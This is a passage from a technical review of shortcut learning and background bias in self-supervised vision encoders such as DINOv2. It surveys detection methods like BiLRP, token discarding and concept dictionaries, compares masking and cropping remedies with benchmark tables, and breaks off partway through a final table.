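Associations between neighbouring objects can also form inside the encoder before anyone trains a classifier. In *object coupling*, the features at one object's position contain information from another object. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* attributes this coupling to objects often appearing together, but the experiments it cites from *Mind Your Augmentation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) support a somewhat different explanation.

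Qiu and colleagues studied methods that train the features of individual patches or regions. In these methods, the student has to match the teacher's features for a region even when a mask hides most of it or the two views of the image barely overlap, so it has to rely on the surroundings, as it does for DINOv2's hidden patches. Those surroundings would be more informative if they contained objects that often appear with the hidden one, but the experiment varied how much of an object was hidden, not how often two objects appear together.

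The test needs an object $A$, an object $B$ from a different category, and a picture containing both. The researchers removed increasing shares of $A$'s patches and compared the features at its position with those of $B$. Let $z_A$ be the features of $A$ alone, $z_{A|B}$ the features at $A$'s position when $B$ is also in the picture, and $z_B$ the features of $B$ alone. With $\theta$ as the angle between two feature vectors, the *coupling ratio* is

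$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\max\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}-\theta(z_{A|B},z_B),\,\epsilon\right)}{\max\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}-\theta(z_A,z_B),\,\epsilon\right)}$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose the features of a cow alone and a man alone are 80 degrees apart, and putting the man beside the cow reduces the angle to 72 degrees. The ratio is then (90 − 72)/(90 − 80) = 1.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that the man had not moved the cow's features towards his own.

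The ratio stayed close to 1 for DINO and other methods that train only a summary of the whole image. For iBOT, which adds the masked-patch loss, it averaged 1.43 after 800 passes through COCO and 1.80 in a shorter run of 200. The features at $A$'s position moved further towards $B$ as more of $A$ disappeared.

Changes to the training method support this explanation. Masks that avoid hiding too much of any region lowered iBOT's ratio from 1.43 to 1.35. In the shorter runs, the ratio fell from 1.80 to 1.16 when the student also had to match regions surrounded by parts of an unrelated image. An earlier paper, *De-coupling and De-positioning Dense Self-supervised Learning* (2023), found coupling in convolutional networks by placing two objects side by side on a black background. The coupling was stronger in deeper layers, where each feature draws on a larger area of the image.

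The iBOT result is indirect evidence about DINOv2. Both models use the masked-patch loss, but the iBOT encoders were small and trained only on COCO, while DINOv2 was trained on a far larger collection with additional losses. The ratio of 1.43 is therefore not a reliable estimate for DINOv2.

Typicality bias also doesn't require coupling. DINO showed almost no coupling in this test, yet the probe on its features had a 19.3-point gap on STRANGE-Bench. Even if each patch token described only its own object, a summary of the whole image would include both the cow and the man, and a classifier could learn to use either.

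## How an unknown shortcut is found

Swapping a bird's background or putting a toilet beside a cow tests for a shortcut somebody already suspects. A person sorting their own animal photographs usually has only species labels, with no record of which pictures contain a fence, a handler or a watermark, so there are no groups from which to calculate worst-group accuracy. Several methods can suggest what a classifier relies on without such records, but each misses certain kinds of shortcut.

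### Tracing a similarity back to pixels

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) takes an image and one output of a network, such as the score for "cow", and divides that number among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards. Let $z_{jk}$ be the amount that neuron $j$ contributes to neuron $k$ in the next layer. In the simplest version, the neurons that feed into $k$ share its relevance $R_k$ in proportion to their contributions:

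$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}z_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

If a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and receives contributions of 3, 2 and 1, it passes back 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Repeating this step down to the input produces a heat map.

A frozen encoder has no score for "cow", only a feature vector $\Phi(x)$. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, therefore explained the similarity of two images, measured as the dot product of their feature vectors. Their method, BiLRP, runs LRP on every feature $k$ in both images and multiplies the results:

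$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,x')=\sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x))\otimes\mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying each pixel's share in one image by each pixel's share in the other. Suppose a feature has the value 4 in a photograph of an angler with a fish, with 3 coming from the angler's face and 1 from the fish. In a second photograph it has the value 2, all from another angler's face. The feature adds 4 × 2 = 8 to the similarity, of which 6 comes from the two faces and 2 from the fish paired with the second face. The output is a set of lines connecting patches of one image to patches of the other.

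Similarities matter because a linear classifier often depends on them. The score of a support vector machine, one common type, is a weighted sum of similarities to the training images $x_i$:

$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x_i)+\theta$$

If two images are similar because of a printed label, the classifier can inherit that mistake, but its learned weights $\alpha_i$ may also cancel the label's effect. BiLRP alone therefore shows only which features could become shortcuts.

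### Logos, anglers and X-ray labels

The "Clever Hans" of the title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Kauffmann and colleagues looked for the same kind of success in four convolutional encoders: SimCLR, Barlow Twins (which also matches crops), CLIP, and PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images. They tested no DINO model, so their findings apply to the DINO family only by analogy, although LRP does have versions for transformers.

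The medical test combined 2,597 COVID-negative chest X-rays from one collection with 535 positive and negative X-rays from a more varied one. A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's features reached 88.6% accuracy with both classes weighted equally. On the varied collection alone, it reached 75.2% and wrongly flagged 40% of the negative cases as positive. BiLRP traced the similarity between positive X-rays to writing on the images. Unlike the breakdown of accuracy by collection, BiLRP did not require a record of where each X-ray came from.

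The team also trained linear classifiers to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish, using ImageNet pictures. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a text logo in the corner of both pictures, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. In the fish photographs, SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched people's bodies and CLIP matched their faces, and none of the three responded to the fish.

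The team then tested both suspicions by inserting a logo into every truck picture, and by restricting the fish test to photographs with people and rebalancing the classes. The scores are accuracy percentages.

| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, only with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
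| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo test is good evidence because the logo is the only thing that changes. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points and the other encoders' by at most 0.6, so the logo covering part of the truck cannot alone explain CLIP's drop. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text raised its accuracy on the pictures with logos to 85.0%.

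The fish test is weaker, because photographs with people may also have smaller or partly hidden fish. The network trained with labels also lost 2.0 points. Barlow Twins lost 5.5 points more than that, SimCLR 1.6 more and CLIP 0.7 more. The result for Barlow Twins fits Kauffmann and colleagues' explanation that a person in the middle of the picture is enough to match two crops.

BiLRP is better at finding compact shortcuts than diffuse ones. Its display leaves out pairs of patches that contribute almost nothing, but 100 patches of grass in each of two photographs form 10,000 pairs, and their tiny contributions can add up. The lines show where the similarity comes from but not which property causes it, so a line between two meadows could reflect their colour, texture or lighting. Someone also has to choose the pairs of images and look at them.

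### Removing patches one at a time

A vision transformer allows a more direct test, because it can process an image with some patch tokens missing. A convolutional network needs the missing region filled in, and may react to the fill. *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a convolutional network classified a partly masked panda as a soccer ball, while transformers that received only the remaining tokens still recognised the panda.

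Kang and colleagues start with an image, a classifier and a box around the target. They remove one of the 196 tokens, run the network again, and record how much its confidence in the correct class changes:

$$z_k=\big|\hat y-\hat y^{(-k)}\big|$$

Repeating this for every token gives a map of influence. Two ratios then compare the tokens outside the box with those inside, one using the largest influence in each region and the other using the average. Suppose the largest influence is 0.05 on a cow and 0.10 on a watermark beside it, while the averages are 0.02 inside the box and 0.005 outside. The maximum ratio is 2, which reveals the watermark, but the average ratio is only 0.25.

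The experiments used three ViT-B/16 networks, one trained with labels, one with DINO and one with MAE. They did not include DINOv2. Kang and colleagues excluded 11,221 ImageNet images whose bounding boxes covered almost the whole image. The table gives separate mean ratios for the 26,317 remaining images that all three networks classified correctly and the 12,458 that at least one got wrong. Small targets are those with boxes of at most 40 tokens.

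| Network | Correct: maximum | Correct: average | Correct, small targets: maximum | Misclassified: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

DINO depended least on individual patches outside the target, and its advantage was much larger on images that every network classified correctly. MAE was also trained without labels but had high ratios, so training without labels does not produce this result by itself.

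The same method also identified problem classes. Among correctly classified images, DINO's average maximum ratio was 4.83 for ping-pong balls and 3.26 for hockey pucks. These targets are tiny, and in sports photographs the networks tended to respond to the people instead. DINO's ratio of 3.69 for "space bar" is less clearly an error, because ImageNet has nearly identical pictures under "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard". Some boxes are also inconsistent. In the class "rapeseed", one box covers a few plants and another covers the whole field, so the same kind of flower counts as target in one picture and background in the other.

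Removing one token at a time can badly underestimate background bias. If any one of 100 grass patches is enough to suggest a cow, removing one changes almost nothing. DINO's low ratios are therefore good evidence against reliance on watermarks and other small cues, but weak evidence against reliance on large backgrounds such as a meadow. The absolute value in $z_k$ also hides whether a patch supports the correct class or distracts from it, so the sign of the change is worth keeping.

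Token removal takes 197 passes through the network per image, or almost a million for 5,000 images. Kang and colleagues tried to avoid this by calculating the ratios from the CLS token's attention in the last layer. For images that DINO classified correctly, the average ratios from attention and token removal had a correlation of 0.81. For the network trained with labels, the correlation was only 0.23. Attention may thus be adequate for an initial screening of many images with DINO, but the result does not extend to large DINOv2 encoders, whose attention maps describe little of their output.

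### Comparing how two encoders group images

The way an encoder groups photographs can also reveal a shortcut. *Representational Difference Explanations* describes a method that searches for images that one encoder places close together and another places far apart. It needs only the two encoders and a set of images, without labels or bounding boxes.

The method first replaces distances with ranks, so the third-closest image to image $i$ is at distance 3. With $D_A$ and $D_B$ as the ranks under the two encoders, the difference for images $i$ and $j$ is

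$$G^{ij}=\tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{D_A^{ij}-D_B^{ij}}{\min(D_A^{ij},D_B^{ij})}\right)$$

Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to close neighbours. If a pair has rank 1 under encoder $A$ and 101 under $B$, the fraction is −100. If the ranks are 500 and 600, it is only −0.2, although they also differ by 100. The constant $\gamma$ controls how quickly the score levels off. A clustering program collects images with strongly negative scores, and a person looks at a grid of them to decide what they have in common.

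The primate comparison used this method on gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys. DINO had groups of siamangs on grass, primates behind fences, distant primates among branches and greenery, and poor-quality images, such as video stills and pictures taken through glass. DINOv2 separated gibbons swinging in trees from spider monkeys in trees, which DINO mixed together.

Yet linear probes on the two encoders were almost equally accurate, at 91.8% for DINO and 92.1% for DINOv2. Either the probe on DINO gave the fences little weight, or fences were as helpful in the test photographs as in the training photographs. The accuracies cannot distinguish these explanations, but testing the probes on photographs of the same species in different enclosures could.

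Because the method subtracts one encoder's groups from the other's, it misses any shortcut the encoders share. If both group images of cows on grass together, that group disappears from the result. Comparing DINOv2 with an encoder trained on similar data is therefore a poor way to find shortcuts that come from the data. The method also compares every pair of images, and the experiments used at most about 5,000 images.

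### A dictionary of features

Dictionary methods examine a single encoder, so they do not have this blind spot. They try to write each token's feature vector as a sum of a few recurring vectors, called concepts. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 concepts for the DINOv2 ViT-B with four registers. If the rows of $A$ are the tokens' feature vectors, the rows of $D$ the concepts, and $Z$ the strength of each concept in each token, the method solves

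$$\min_{Z,D}\lVert A-ZD\rVert_F^2,\qquad Z\ge 0,\quad \lVert Z_i\rVert_0\le 8$$

The dictionary allows each token at most eight active concepts. Each concept is a weighted average of real feature vectors, which keeps it within their range and makes the dictionary more consistent from one run to the next. Fel and colleagues trained the dictionary on 1.4 million ImageNet images, and it reproduced more than 88% of the variation in the features.

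A linear probe's score for class $c$ then divides into contributions from the concepts:

$$w_c\cdot f\approx\sum_i z_i\,(w_c\cdot d_i)$$

A researcher can sort these terms, display the images in which the most important concepts are strongest, and name those concepts. If "chain-link fence" ranked high for siamangs, the fence might be a shortcut.

For many ImageNet classes, the most important concepts included one that is active around the object but not on it, which Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept. For the rabbit class, a heat map of this concept would highlight the grass but not the rabbit. When they removed the object, the concept disappeared from the background too. The patches around the rabbit evidently carry information that there is a rabbit somewhere in the picture, so the heat map alone could be mistaken for evidence of background bias.

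The removal test rules out a simple grass detector, but not a concept that needs both a rabbit and grass. Testing for this would require keeping the rabbit and replacing the grass. Fel and colleagues are similarly cautious about what the concepts do. They may represent "the object is here, but not in this patch", or they may just spread evidence for the object over the whole image, which could let the classifier still recognise a partly hidden rabbit.

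Other concepts don't correspond to any location in the image. A blog post about the same work, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes hundreds that are active only on register tokens and reflect properties such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style and wide-angle distortion. Any of these could be a shortcut. If one zoo photographed all its gibbons with the same wide-angle lens, a classifier could learn to recognize gibbons by the distortion, and no heat map over the patches would show this.

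A dictionary can also miss a shortcut that lies in the part of the features it fails to reproduce. People can overlook one as well, because they usually name a concept after the images where it is strongest, a practice that *Representational Difference Explanations* criticises as incomplete. If a concept responds to all rounded shapes but most strongly to circles, a viewer may conclude that it responds only to circles. Similarly, a concept that looks like "cow" might also respond, more weakly, to every green field.

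*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* cites growing evidence that detectors for named concepts respond to more than the region they are named for, so a prediction of "has a black bill" can depend heavily on features outside the bill. A "fence" detector trained on frozen features could likewise respond to a zoo photograph without a fence. A high score is a reason to check the photograph, but it does not establish that a fence is there.

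### One synthetic image per class

Cazenavette and colleagues use images to summarise what a linear probe learns. Their method, *linear gradient matching*, takes a frozen encoder $\phi$ and a labelled training set, and produces one artificial image per class. Together, these images can replace the training set to train the probe.

At each step, the method draws a random linear classifier $W$ and calculates its cross-entropy loss on a batch of real images and on the synthetic ones. It then finds the gradient of each loss, meaning the direction in which $W$ would have to change to reduce or increase it, and compares the two directions:

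$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}=1-\cos\!\left(\mathrm{vec}\,\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{real}}}{\partial W},\ \mathrm{vec}\,\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{syn}}}{\partial W}\right)$$

The loss is zero when both sets of images would update the classifier's weights in the same direction. Gradient descent changes the pixels of the synthetic images for 5,000 steps while the encoder stays fixed.

The gradient for a single image explains why a shortcut can appear in the picture. If $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, then

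$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W}=(p-y)\,\phi(x)^\top$$

Each training image thus pushes the classifier along its whole feature vector, including whatever the encoder stored about the background. When nearly all the bulldogs are in a jungle, their average push contains both jungle and bulldog features. The synthetic image has to reproduce that push, so it will tend to show whichever the encoder represents more strongly.

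On Spawrious, the images optimised through DINOv2 show dogs, while those optimised through MoCo-v3 show mostly scenery. This difference matches the two encoders' accuracies there and suggests that a probe on MoCo-v3 learns a direction dominated by scenery.

An image with no recognisable dog does not prove that MoCo-v3's features lack information about dogs, since a probe on them can tell 120 breeds apart. A recognisable dog also does not prove that a probe on DINOv2 does not use the scene. The loss rewards a match in overall direction, so a weaker background component can remain without being obvious to a viewer. A cue in 3% of the training pictures may also leave no visible trace when there is only one image per class.

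On ImageNet, a probe trained on one synthetic DINOv2 image per class was 75.0% accurate, compared with 83.0% for the full training set and 50.3% for one random photograph per class. The synthetic images therefore contain most, but not all, of what a probe needs. They are also unlike typical members of their class. In a comparison on ten kinds of fruit, their features often lay at the edge of the class's cluster or outside it, which suggests that they exaggerate whatever separates the classes.

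The method's constraints also affect how the pictures look. Optimising pixels directly produces patterns that suit one encoder but are hard for people to interpret. Cazenavette and colleagues instead build each image from layers of increasing resolution, from a single pixel to 256 by 256, and apply random flips, crops and noise during training. Both encoders had the same constraints, so the contrast between dogs and scenery is more informative than either picture alone. A further test would be to paint over the dog in a DINOv2 image and retrain the probe. If accuracy barely changed, the visible dog was not necessary for training the probe.

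### Why a heat map on the object is not enough

Many methods for explaining a transformer's output highlight the final patch tokens that mattered most. They rely on each token still describing mainly its own patch, but this can be false because attention mixes content between tokens. Suppose an image shows a man and a cow, and each of 12 layers replaces 5% of the content of a token on the cow's flank with content from the man's patches. After the last layer, 46% of the token's content would come from the man ($1-0.95^{12}$), so a heat map could highlight only the cow even though the classifier used the man. Real layers do more than take averages, so the 46% only illustrates how small exchanges add up.

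*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* measures this leakage between parts of the same object. For bird photographs, a linear classifier receives only the features inside one part, such as the head, and has to predict attributes of every part, including the wings. The *part specificity* of part $g$ is the difference between how well the right and wrong parts predict its attributes:

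$$\mathrm{PS}_g=\frac{1}{|K_g^+|}\sum_{k\in K_g^+}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k-\frac{1}{|K_g^-|}\sum_{k\in K_g^-}\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$$

$K_g^+$ contains the regions that overlap with part $g$, and $K_g^-$ contains the others. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a region's features predict the attributes. With DINOv3, the head's features predicted wing attributes almost as well as the wing's features.

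Correlation between parts can also cause a low score. If birds with black heads usually have black wings, head color predicts wing color without any leakage. The paper therefore repeats the test with early masking, which rules out leakage. The correct part then has a much clearer advantage, so correlation cannot explain the whole result.

This evidence concerns a bird's head and wing, not a bird and the lake behind it. But the same attention operation connects both pairs, and the "Elsewhere" concepts are an example of patches around an object containing information about it. A heat map that highlights the cow therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses the field, and one that highlights the field may reflect information about the cow.

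Removing a patch before the first layer avoids this particular problem, and LRP traces relevance back through all the layers to the pixels. Maps of attention or concept strength in the last layer do neither, and are better for finding possible shortcuts than for ruling them out.

### A workable order of checks

The easiest place to start is with the classifier's most confident mistakes. If it labels a cow "horse", the 20 training photographs with the most similar features may all contain riders or reins. If there are records such as each photograph's camera, date or source, it is also worth measuring accuracy separately for each group, because the X-ray classifier failed on one of its two sources and its overall score didn't show this. When the mistakes don't point to a likely shortcut, a dictionary or a comparison with a second encoder can provide other candidates.

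The next step is to remove regions from those photographs before the encoder's first layer, in blocks large enough to cover diffuse cues. Removing the cow, the man and the field in turn and comparing the scores for "horse" indicates which region supports the mistake. If the photographs have no bounding boxes, a segmentation program can mark the regions. A drop in the score is suggestive but not proof, because images with large holes are unusual and the hole itself may lower the score.

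A suspected shortcut must also appear often enough in the training data for the classifier to have learned it. Kauffmann and colleagues used an object detector to sort fish photographs by whether they contained a person, and the same approach works for horses and cows. If people appear in 60% of the horse photographs and 3% of the cow photographs, a person is a plausible shortcut. If the shares are equal, the presence of a person cannot by itself help the classifier tell horses from cows, although a more specific feature, such as a person holding a rein, still might.

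Editing the image is the decisive check. Suppose researchers take 200 photographs of cows without people, all of which the classifier labels correctly. They paste a man with a rein into one copy of each photograph, and a bush of the same size into the same place in another copy. If the label changes to "horse" in 46 photographs with the man and 5 with the bush, about 41 of the 46 changes are due to the man and rein rather than to pasting or covering part of the scene. Pasting the man without the rein would then show which of the two matters.

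To test a suspected background, the control is a different background of the usual kind. If cows are pasted onto a beach, a second set should be pasted onto another pasture, so that both sets have the same cut edges. The opposite edit, erasing the man from horse photographs, also helps because a classifier may use him only when the animal is hard to recognise. If none of these edits changes the predictions, the suspected cue is probably harmless for this classifier, but the classifier may still rely on another cue.

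The edited pairs can also help show whether the problem is in the encoder or the classifier. If adding the man changes the feature vector a lot but barely changes the scores, the features contain information about him that the classifier hardly uses. If adding him raises the "horse" score a lot relative to the "cow" score, new classifier weights may remove the effect, unless he shifts the features in the same direction that distinguishes horses from cows.

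## Cropping and masking the image

If a man beside a cow leads a classifier to call the cow a horse, the most direct remedy is to keep him out of the classifier's input. A program can black out everything except the cow, drop the patches that show anything else, or crop a small square around the cow. Each approach needs a way to find the cow and has to remove the man before the encoder mixes his features with the cow's.

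### Before the encoder or after it

Let $x$ be the image, $h$ the encoder and $g$ the classifier. The mask $m$ is 1 on the target and 0 elsewhere, and $m'$ is the same mask reduced to one value per patch. Early and late masking then differ only in where the multiplication takes place:

$$y_{\text{early}}=g\big(h(x\odot m)\big),\qquad y_{\text{late}}=g\big(h(x)\odot m'\big)$$

Because self-attention mixes information between patches, late masking may leave traces of the man in the cow's patch tokens.

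*Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* measured how much this matters for birds. The team trained a segmentation network on the annotated bird outlines in CUB and used its masks to train classifiers for the 200 species. They tested the classifiers on ordinary CUB photographs and on Waterbird200, which has misleading backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent for DINOv2 ViT-B. The classifier received the average of the patch tokens, either alone or with the CLS token.

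| Classifier input | Mask | CUB, frozen | Waterbird200, frozen | Waterbird200, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token and patch average | none | 89.2 | 76.6 | 68.4 |
| CLS token and patch average | late | 88.6 | 76.6 | 74.8 |
| CLS token and patch average | early | 90.1 | 86.9 | 88.8 |
| Patch average only | none | 62.2 | 24.7 | 67.7 |
| Patch average only | late | 84.2 | 71.6 | 84.5 |
| Patch average only | early | 72.2 | 66.4 | 89.2 |

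The results from averaging the frozen encoder's patch tokens are the clearest evidence that background information had reached the bird's patches. With a late mask, the classifier received only tokens from the bird, but changing the background lowered its accuracy by more than 12 points. With an early mask, the drop was less than 6 points. The segmentation network was somewhat less accurate on the pasted birds, but early and late masking both used its masks, so poor outlines are unlikely to explain the difference.

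Early masking scores lower than late masking in those two rows, probably because the average still includes tokens from the blacked-out area. When the classifier also received the CLS token, late masking of the frozen encoder did not improve the score, while early masking added 10 points.

Convolutional networks, whose features depend more on their immediate surroundings, responded differently. For a frozen ConvNeXt-B, late masking raised accuracy on Waterbird200 from 66.0% to 78.0%, close to the 80.1% with early masking. For a fine-tuned ConvNeXt-S, masking after the last stage gave 77.2% accuracy, masking one stage earlier gave 81.2%, and masking the image itself gave 88.0%.

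Early masking also did not reduce accuracy on familiar backgrounds. The frozen DINOv2 classifier was slightly more accurate on masked CUB photographs than on whole ones, so habitat added little useful information for identifying the species.

The team also masked only the training images or only the test images. The frozen ViT-B classifier scored 76.6% on Waterbird200 when trained and tested on whole images, 83.0% when only the test images were masked, and 82.2% when only the training images were masked. Masking only the training images therefore gave more than half of the total gain without requiring a segmentation program at test time. The encoder's features for the whole test images had not changed, so this gain came from classifier weights that gave the background less influence.

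### Learning the mask from class labels

Outlines of the target object are expensive to produce, and most image datasets don't include them. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* describes iFAM, a method that learns to make masks from class labels alone. It uses two copies of DINOv2 ViT-B, one to choose which patches to keep and one to classify the image from those patches.

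The first copy processes the whole image. It compares each patch token with learned vectors, called prototypes, which represent $K$ parts of the foreground. One part might cover birds' heads and another their wings. Each patch gets weights for the $K$ parts and the background that add up to 1. Training uses class labels and extra losses that push the prototypes apart and favour compact, consistent parts.

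The method then assigns each patch to the region with the highest weight and merges the foreground parts into one mask, with $s_i=1$ for the patches it keeps. With soft weights, if a patch showing the man had a foreground weight of 0.1, it would still contribute its features scaled by 0.1.

The second copy classifies the image with an extra term in every attention layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt D}+M\right)V$$

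The entry $M_{ij}$ is 0 when the mask keeps both patch $i$ and patch $j$, and $-\infty$ otherwise. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, no kept patch can attend to a removed one. A hard choice has no useful gradient, so during training the method uses the hard mask to make the prediction and the soft weights to calculate the update. The second copy's errors can then change which patches the first copy selects.

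The next table compares iFAM with masks based on annotated outlines. The Waterbirds column shows worst-group accuracy with two classes, and the Waterbird200 column shows average accuracy with 200 classes.

| Method | Source of the mask | Waterbirds | Waterbird200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | no mask | 95.8 | 68.4 |
| Late mask | annotated outlines | 84.0 | 74.8 |
| Early mask | annotated outlines | 97.2 | 88.8 |
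| iFAM | class labels | 97.0 | 86.2 |

iFAM came within three points of early masking with annotated outlines on both tests. Its advantage over an unmasked network is small on Waterbirds but almost 18 points on Waterbird200, where fine-tuning had made DINOv2 rely more on the background. The late mask's poor result on Waterbirds is harder to explain. Leakage could cancel the benefit of a mask, but it does not explain why the masked network did worse than the unmasked one.

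On ImageNet-9, iFAM reduced ViT-B's background gap from 6.0 points to 2.4 and raised accuracy on random backgrounds from 87.1% to 91.1%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs hardly changed (84.3% compared with 84.6%).

With four parts, the full iFAM method scored 86.1% on Waterbird200. It scored 76.0% without the second stage and 85.7% with soft masks, so processing the image again without the background accounted for nearly all of the gain. With a single part and no losses to shape that part, it scored 80.2%.

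Those shaping losses matter because the mask only keeps pixels outside it from reaching the second stage. The first stage still processes the whole image. If it learned to keep a few extra patches whenever a lake was present, the mask's outline would carry information about the lake to the second stage. A selector trained only to make classification easy could also keep the lake itself, because the lake predicts the label.

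Even with the shaping losses, iFAM sometimes selects the wrong things. On its version of the MetaShift cats and dogs test, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with four parts but only 78.8% with eight, because one of the eight selected indoor furnishings. Removing that part after training raised accuracy to 81.7%. A person can spot such a part by looking at a few masks, or a program can remove each part in turn and check accuracy on validation images. But the automatic check needs validation images in which furnishings do not predict "cat". If they predict it as well there as in training, removing the part will appear to hurt accuracy.

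### One encoder chooses, another describes

Rammohan and colleagues take a simpler approach, Attending on Attention, which uses two frozen DINOv2 encoders. It uses the small encoder to choose two square crops and the largest encoder to extract features from them. This combines the better attention maps of small encoders with the richer features of large ones.

The small encoder's attention map, averaged over heads and enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, gives each pixel a weight $a(u,v)$. The method places crops in order of size, largest first. Crop $c_k$, with sides of length $s_k$, goes where it captures the most attention without overlapping an earlier crop:

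$$c_k=\underset{\substack{c\ \text{of size}\ s_k\times s_k\\ c\,\cap\, c_j=\varnothing\ \text{for all}\ j<k}}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{(u,v)\in c}a(u,v)$$

Suppose the map has only 16 cells, with these percentages of the attention:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2&3&17\\3&13&14&2\\2&12&15&4\\2&3&4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first crop is two cells wide and has nine possible positions. The central position captures 13 + 14 + 12 + 15 = 54%, and the next best, in the top right corner, captures 3 + 17 + 14 + 2 = 36%. The first crop therefore goes in the centre, although the brightest single cell is elsewhere. The second crop is one cell wide and goes to the brightest cell outside the first crop, which is the corner cell with 17%. If the central cells show a cow's body and the corner cell shows a man's hand, the classifier receives one crop of each.

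In the experiments, the crops were 64 and 32 pixels wide and together covered about 10% of the image. The method enlarges each crop to 224 pixels and passes it through the second encoder separately, so patches outside the crops cannot affect the features. It then joins the two feature vectors and trains a linear classifier on them.

### What crops gain and lose

The table gives worst-group accuracy for linear classifiers on whole images and on crops, except for MetaShift Animals, where it gives worst-class accuracy. ViT-S was used to select the crops in both cases.

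| Test | ViT-S, whole image | ViT-S, crops | ViT-G, whole image | ViT-G, crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7 | 80.4 | 92.8 | 95.3 |
| Spawrious one-to-one | 71.7 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 79.9 |
| Spawrious many-to-many | 25.0 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 64.6 |
| MetaShift cats and dogs | 56.0 | 68.3 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| MetaShift Animals | 63.2 | 67.0 | 75.9 | 70.8 |

Crops helped most on the many-to-many version of Spawrious, where the training images give the classifier no reason to avoid using the scene. They helped ViT-S on every test, but with ViT-G they made little difference on cats and dogs and lowered worst-class accuracy on MetaShift Animals by five points.

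Some of the gain for ViT-S comes from enlarging the crop, which spreads the animal over more patches. Enlarging the whole image to 518 pixels does the same without removing any background. The enlarged image gave 81.6% on Waterbirds and 68.3% on MetaShift Animals, slightly more than the crops did, but only 60.9% on cats and dogs, compared with 68.3% for the crops. On many-to-many Spawrious, average accuracy rose from 66.6% to 72.6% with the enlarged image and to 82.4% with the crops. The evidence that removing the background helps is therefore strongest on Spawrious and on cats and dogs.

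The loss on MetaShift Animals has at least two possible causes. The surroundings may help identify an animal, or the crops may cut off too much of the animal. A square covering 8% of a close-up elephant might show only skin. With ViT-S, accuracy on the worst class rose from 61.8% with one 64-pixel crop to 68.3% with four. Extra crops restore both the surroundings and the animal, so this result fits either explanation. On one-to-one Spawrious, however, more crops lowered average accuracy from 91.5% to 86.0%.

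To check that the position of the crops mattered, Rammohan and colleagues kept ViT-G as the second encoder and chose the crops in other ways. These are worst-group accuracies:

| Choice of crop | Spawrious one-to-one | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 77.7 | 92.8 |
| Random position | 25.9 | 47.4 |
| Centre | 43.5 | 86.3 |
| Attention of ViT-G | 73.8 | 89.9 |
| Attention of ViT-S | 79.9 | 94.4 |
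| Centre of the annotated box | not available | 93.8 |

Random crops were far worse than whole images, so smaller inputs alone do not explain the benefit. On Waterbirds, crops chosen by ViT-S did about as well as crops centred on the annotated box.

The centre crop did poorly here partly because it was small. A 128-pixel-wide centre crop, also with ViT-G, reached 94.9% on Waterbirds, 0.4 points below the two-crop method. On MetaShift Animals, a centre crop scored 72.4% and the attention crops 70.8%. A fixed crop may be good enough for photographs with the animal in the middle. On the one-to-one version of Spawrious, however, average accuracy was 72.6% with a centre crop and 89.2% with attention crops.

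The method needs an extra pass through the small encoder and one pass through the large encoder for each crop. On an A100 GPU, ViT-G took 54 milliseconds to process a whole image. The two-crop method took 153 milliseconds and used about twice the arithmetic. Much of the added time goes into choosing the crops, because even a single crop took 98 milliseconds, though it used only 2% more arithmetic than the whole image. Better code could probably shorten that step.

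iFAM also processes each image twice, but its second pass covers only the selected patches. If those make up 30% of the image, the total arithmetic is about 30% more than for one ViT-B. It has to train on each new dataset, however, which took about three hours on eight A100s for Waterbirds.

### Learned and pretrained attention

iFAM learns where to look from the labels of each dataset, while Attending on Attention relies on a map that DINOv2 produced without knowing the task. Rammohan and colleagues argue that learned attention overfits the training set and pretrained attention generalises better. They retrained iFAM with four and eight parts on all five benchmarks:

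| Test | iFAM, 4 parts | iFAM, 8 parts | Attention crops with ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 96.0 | 96.1 | 95.3 |
| Spawrious one-to-one | 80.6 | 76.1 | 79.9 |
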